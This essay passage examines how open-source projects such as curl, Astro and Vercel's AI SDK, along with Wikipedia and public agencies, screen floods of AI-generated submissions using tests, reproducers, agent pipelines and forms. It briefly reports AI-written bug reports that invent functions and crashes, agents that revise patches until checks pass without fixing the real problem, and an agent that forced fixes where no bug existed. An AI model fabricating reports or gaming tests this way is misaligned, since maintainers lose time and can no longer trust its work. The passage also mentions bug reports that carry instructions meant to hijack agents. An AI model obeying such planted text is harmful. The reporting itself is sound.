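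Even a limit per tenant can be unfair, since a tenant whose landlord neglects the heating in January, the damp in February and the roof in March has good reason to complain three times. Courts can restrict a vexatious litigant once the pattern is clear. A complaint office could do the same and leave everyone else free to complain whenever something breaks.

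## Checking the work instead of the sender

Fees, vouches and limits all sort submissions by who sent them or what the sender gave up. A recipient can instead make review faster, so that a worthless submission wastes little time and the sender's motives matter less. In the earlier example, a maintainer stopped reading strangers' pull requests because only 5% were good, so spending half an hour on each one saved just 15 minutes on average. If better tools cut the reading to ten minutes, it becomes worthwhile again even if still only 5% are good, and strangers don't have to prove anything first.

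### curl's automatic tests

Code is unusually easy to check because a computer can run it. According to curl's *Continuous Integration for curl*, every pull request triggers automatic jobs that build the changed program on Linux, macOS, Windows and other systems, run the test suite and check the code's style. If a job fails, the request gets a red X and the contributor has to fix the problem. *curl CI performance and reliability* reports about 170 jobs per request.

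Computers can check contributions cheaply. In the 30 days to November 24, curl ran its tests 37,004 times on 330 recorded changes, using 398 days of computer time (curl, 2026). If each run used four processor cores at $0.03 per core per hour, testing cost about $3.50 per change, compared with $20 for a 20-minute human review. The same tests also apply to every contributor. In Holterhoff's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg says that if the tests pass and a human reviewer approves, he merges the code and doesn't care whether AI wrote it.

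Suppose tests reject 150 of the 190 bad requests in the earlier example and none of the ten good ones. The maintainer has 50 left to read, and one in five is good, as before AI. But an agent can also run a project's public tests and revise its patch until they pass. Many of the bad pull requests at tldraw had passed every check. Tests still stop such a patch from breaking anything they cover, but they may do little to shorten the queue.

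curl has run into this limit. In the October 24 issue of his newsletter, Stenberg (2026) reported a steep rise in AI-assisted pull requests, some of them poor, with long generated explanations from people who he suspects didn't understand their own change. curl responded by cutting the number of requests each contributor may have open to two. Even with 170 automatic jobs, it needed a rate limit.

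### Demonstrations of a fault

Tests are much less useful for checking vulnerability reports. They confirm that curl still does what its developers thought to test, while a report concerns an alleged fault that the tests missed. The team also had to handle these reports in private, so that attackers wouldn't learn of a flaw before users had a fix. Stenberg points out in the interview that only a few trusted people can work on a secret report, whereas anybody can help with a public pull request.

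Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours or days to assess. For several days in October, curl received about ten a day, which is 20 hours of daily work even at two hours each. Moving minor reports into the open lets more people share the work, but Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, doesn't expect it to reduce the work per report. The team also considered dismissing all low-severity reports, but decided against it because the international program that catalogs vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so somebody else could register a real vulnerability that curl had refused.

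A recipient can make some of this checking faster by requiring a demonstration. For a bug, this is usually a reproducer, a script or set of steps that makes the program fail. Stenberg's slides include an early AI-written report that describes a nonexistent function, an invented debugging session and a crash that never happens. Running a reproducer would have shown within minutes that the report was false.

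Writing a good reproducer used to be a hard part of reporting a bug. Now it takes "a prompt or two", as Stenberg puts it, so a reproducer no longer shows that the reporter made an effort. It is still good evidence of the bug, whoever wrote the script.

A project can also ask for a recording of a fix working, which is useful for visual changes. But recordings are easier to fake than something the maintainer can run. Mentors quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* had received AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist.

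Even an honest demonstration can leave the hardest question open. In late October curl joined a free scanning service run by Anthropic, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, complete with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

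Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but most gave the wrong severity. Many of the faults had never affected a user. The curl team spent days assessing the reports, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed on November 18. The team had asked for the reports and knew who was sending them, so there were no insincere strangers to screen out. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

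### Agents that reproduce, fix and review

Some projects use AI to do the checking. Vercel built a chain of specialized agents for the AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026, the toolkit had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) follows one request through the chain.

In July a user asked for a way to block certain websites from an AI model's web searches. One agent classified this as a feature request. A second confirmed that the feature was missing by writing a small program that tried and failed to use it, then drafted a specification. A third wrote the code and ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked to check that the block worked. A fourth reviewed the change and rated its risks low. Grammel then read the evidence and the code and merged the change.

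A human still reviews the work, but the agents let the reviewer start from evidence instead of a stranger's description. The reviewer can also match effort to risk, glancing at a documentation fix and closely reading anything that changes how other programs use the toolkit. Since a stranger's bug report might contain instructions meant to hijack an agent, each agent works in an isolated environment with only the passwords its task requires.

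Open issues fell 17%, from 1,022 in late June to 844 in early August, and the factory closed more than three-quarters of the issues closed in July. Grammel and Dodds don't say what happened to the 800 pull requests, how much reviewing time the team saved, or how often the team later had to undo a change. Vercel also sells the cloud services the factory runs on.

Astro, a tool for building websites, has had a more striking result. Phillips reports in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count* that open issues fell from over 200 to about 30, without the project closing old ones automatically. Astro's AI agents reproduce a bug, diagnose it, check that the behavior isn't intended, and write a fix. A separate agent handles each step, because a single agent tended to force a fix even when there was no bug. The person who reported the problem then gets a trial version,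 and the software opens a pull request only if that person confirms that it works.

Asking the reporter to try the fix is also a good ordeal in Nichols and Zeckhauser's sense, because only someone who hit the bug has a broken website to test it on. An agent could still reply that the fix works, but that would only send the patch to a human reviewer.

The agents' work is only as good as the checks on it. One Astro agent kept changing the same line to fix a bug, breaking another case each time because no test covered it. It stopped once the maintainers added a comment explaining the line. curl also uses AI reviewers to supplement human ones. Stenberg writes in *A human in control* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that human reviewers are much better overall, but that the bots often spot another problem or two in a complicated change after the humans have run out of objections.

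### Projects that no longer want outside code

A project has less reason to accept a stranger's patch if its own agents can write one. At the rates used earlier, an agent might write a patch for $1, and a person might need $20 worth of time to review it. A stranger who sends the same patch saves the project $1, but the project still has to spend the $20 on review. The project might even review its own agent's patch faster, since a stranger's agent has no record with the team. Grammel, quoted by MacManus, says that when an agent with a particular set of instructions has fixed a certain kind of bug many times, "we develop trust in that particular agent configuration".

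tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. Ruiz argues that when code is easy to write and bad work looks just like good work, outside code is probably worth less than nothing. Flue, a framework for building agents that grew out of Astro's system, also closes every outside pull request, but keeps the idea behind it. A proposed fix becomes an issue and a proposed feature becomes a discussion.

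Contributors to these projects describe problems, argue about designs and test solutions. Ruiz still wants outsiders to contribute "reporting, discussion, perspective, and care". This gives most users a larger role than before, since they could never have written a patch. Phillips says Astro's maintainers had feared bots would distance them from users but now talk to users more, mainly about new features and in the project's chat rooms.

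People who do write code lose more. De Icaza's team had already used its fix for Godot in a real product. That is evidence a freshly generated patch lacks, and a project that turns every patch into an issue may throw it away. Newcomers also lose the usual way of learning a codebase and showing that they could maintain it. Closing pull requests doesn't stop people from flooding the issue tracker, either. A person or an agent still has to work out which problems are real, and a volunteer project may not have a company to pay for the agents.

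### Cheaper ways to refuse

A recipient can also save time by making bad submissions quicker to reject. On the English Wikipedia, a disputed deletion normally goes to a discussion lasting about a week. In August 2025, its editors adopted a rule that lets an administrator delete an AI-written page at once if it contains clear signs that nobody checked it, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or references to works that don't exist.

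An editor can check for these signs in a minute or two, and they have little to do with whether AI wrote the page. The rule doesn't penalize someone who uses a chatbot, reads the draft and verifies the sources. It fits Wikipedia's practice of assuming good faith until there is obvious evidence against it. The rule can't catch everything, because a careless author can delete the chatbot's remarks and leave the errors.

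Django, a widely used framework for building websites, automatically closes pull requests that don't follow its guidelines, with a message explaining what is wrong and how to fix it. Wiles (2026), in *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, says this is working surprisingly well but gives no figures. Wiles advises other projects to be extra nice when they do the same. A sincere beginner can correct the mistake and try again, so a wrong rejection does much less harm than a ban or a lost deposit.

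Refusing pull requests by hand is harder. The number of open requests at DataFusion grew from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) recalls feeling that anyone who had taken the trouble to learn the project deserved a careful review. Lamb now tries to match the effort of the review to the effort of the author. That effort was easy to guess when one account opened 12 requests in under three hours. It is hard to guess from a single request by a new account, so the maintainer has to judge the sender again.

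### What maintainers say they would adopt

For *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers, listed remedies based on their answers, and asked 229 open source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The effort ratings come from the interviews.

| Remedy | Likely or very likely to adopt | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automatic tests | 73% | Low |
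| Closing submissions with obvious red flags unread | 71% | Low |
| Checking that contributors understand their change | 67% | Medium |
| Requiring people to disclose AI use | 63% | Low |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | 62% | Medium |
| AI rules that suit the project's purpose | 60% | Medium |
| Flagging risky submissions, for example by account age | 58% | Medium |
| AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | High |
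| Judging the contributor's intent before the code, or instead of it | 43% | High |
| Verified identity or endorsement | 39% | High |
| Rotating the sorting work, or sharing it with the community | 34% | High |

Every remedy that takes little effort has more than 60% support, and every one that takes a lot has less than half. Deposits and proof of work aren't on the list. The survey measures what people are willing to do, which may differ from what works. Disclosure came fourth, for instance, although people almost immediately stopped giving honest answers on curl's disclosure form.

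Afroz and colleagues warn of a "rigidity trap". A project under pressure shortens its queue with the easiest defenses, which tend to shut people out. These defenses are most likely to catch the clumsy first attempts that projects used to welcome. Since newcomers take a long time to become maintainers, the project looks healthy for years before it runs short of maintainers. This is plausible, but it's a prediction, and the study's sample leaves out projects that had already closed.

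The researchers would rather have contributors explain why a change is needed, how it works and which alternatives failed. This is easy for somebody who has worked on the problem but annoying for somebody sending hundreds of patches. They acknowledge that agents may learn to write such explanations, and that an AI tool for grading them would be as easy to fool as the reviewers it was meant to help.

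### Forms and AI tools in public bodies

Public agencies have also begun to automate some of the checking. In 21 of the 84 flooding cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, the agency introduced AI tools in response. Some British planning authorities use them to gauge opinion across large numbers of public comments, and Brazil uses them to detect fake medical certificates. Nearly all of these tools automate one step, and staff do the rest.

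In another 13 cases the agency made a small change to the service itself. Schmitz and colleagues favor going further and replacing open text boxes with structured forms. A tenant might enter the date the heating failed, the dates of any messages to the landlord, and the remedy they want. Short fields enforce the brevity that Ireland's Data Protection Commission could only ask for, and software can compare dates or fill in details the agency already has. An unusual problem may not fit these fields, so the form also needs a space for anything else. Larger redesigns can take years, which is one reason governments under pressure turn to fees and other hurdles.

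The law limits which decisions agencies can automate. European Union data protection law generally bars purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, though national laws can allow them with safeguards. Germany's general administrative procedure law permits a fully automated decision only where another law provides for it and the decision leaves no discretion or room for judgment. An agency there could let software reject a form with a missing date, but would usually need a person to decide whether a landlord's repair was good enough.

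An official who decides complaints may still depend on AI summaries. If an AI tool reduces a 40-page complaint to half a page and omits the fact that matters, the official decides without knowing that fact. An agency could test for this by having staff read a random sample of complaints in full and counting how often relying on the summary would have led to a different decision.

### What a test can't settle

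Automatic checks work best when someone has already written down what a correct answer looks like. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* describes a project that used AI agents to rewrite curl in another programming language in a little over three weeks, for a reported $8,600. Stenberg argues that this was possible because curl's developers had spent decades writing documentation and thousands of tests, which served as a near-perfect specification.

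Most proposals from strangers have no such specification. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or one nobody has. A test can confirm that a new button works, but maintainers have to decide whether the program should have it. The agent at matplotlib could not have learned from any test of the code that the maintainers were saving the task for a beginner.

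Complaints often depend on facts that only the people involved know. A tenant might say that she phoned the landlord three times in March and that a repairman promised to come back. Phone records may show the calls but not what the repairman said, and AI can now produce a convincing photograph or letter. An ombudsman therefore has to question both sides and compare their answers. This works only if the tenant knows what her complaint says and will stand behind it. If a chatbot added a fourth call that never happened, she needs to notice the error before the landlord does.

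Code also has to keep working long after the tests pass. While the agents were rewriting curl, its own developers merged more than 300 changes, about 200 of them bug fixes, so the copy was already out of date. Every feature a project accepts needs the same kind of upkeep. When Vercel's agents write the code, the employee who merges it can take responsibility for it. With a stranger's patch, the maintainers need to know whether the contributor will still be around when it breaks, and if not, whether they want to maintain it themselves.
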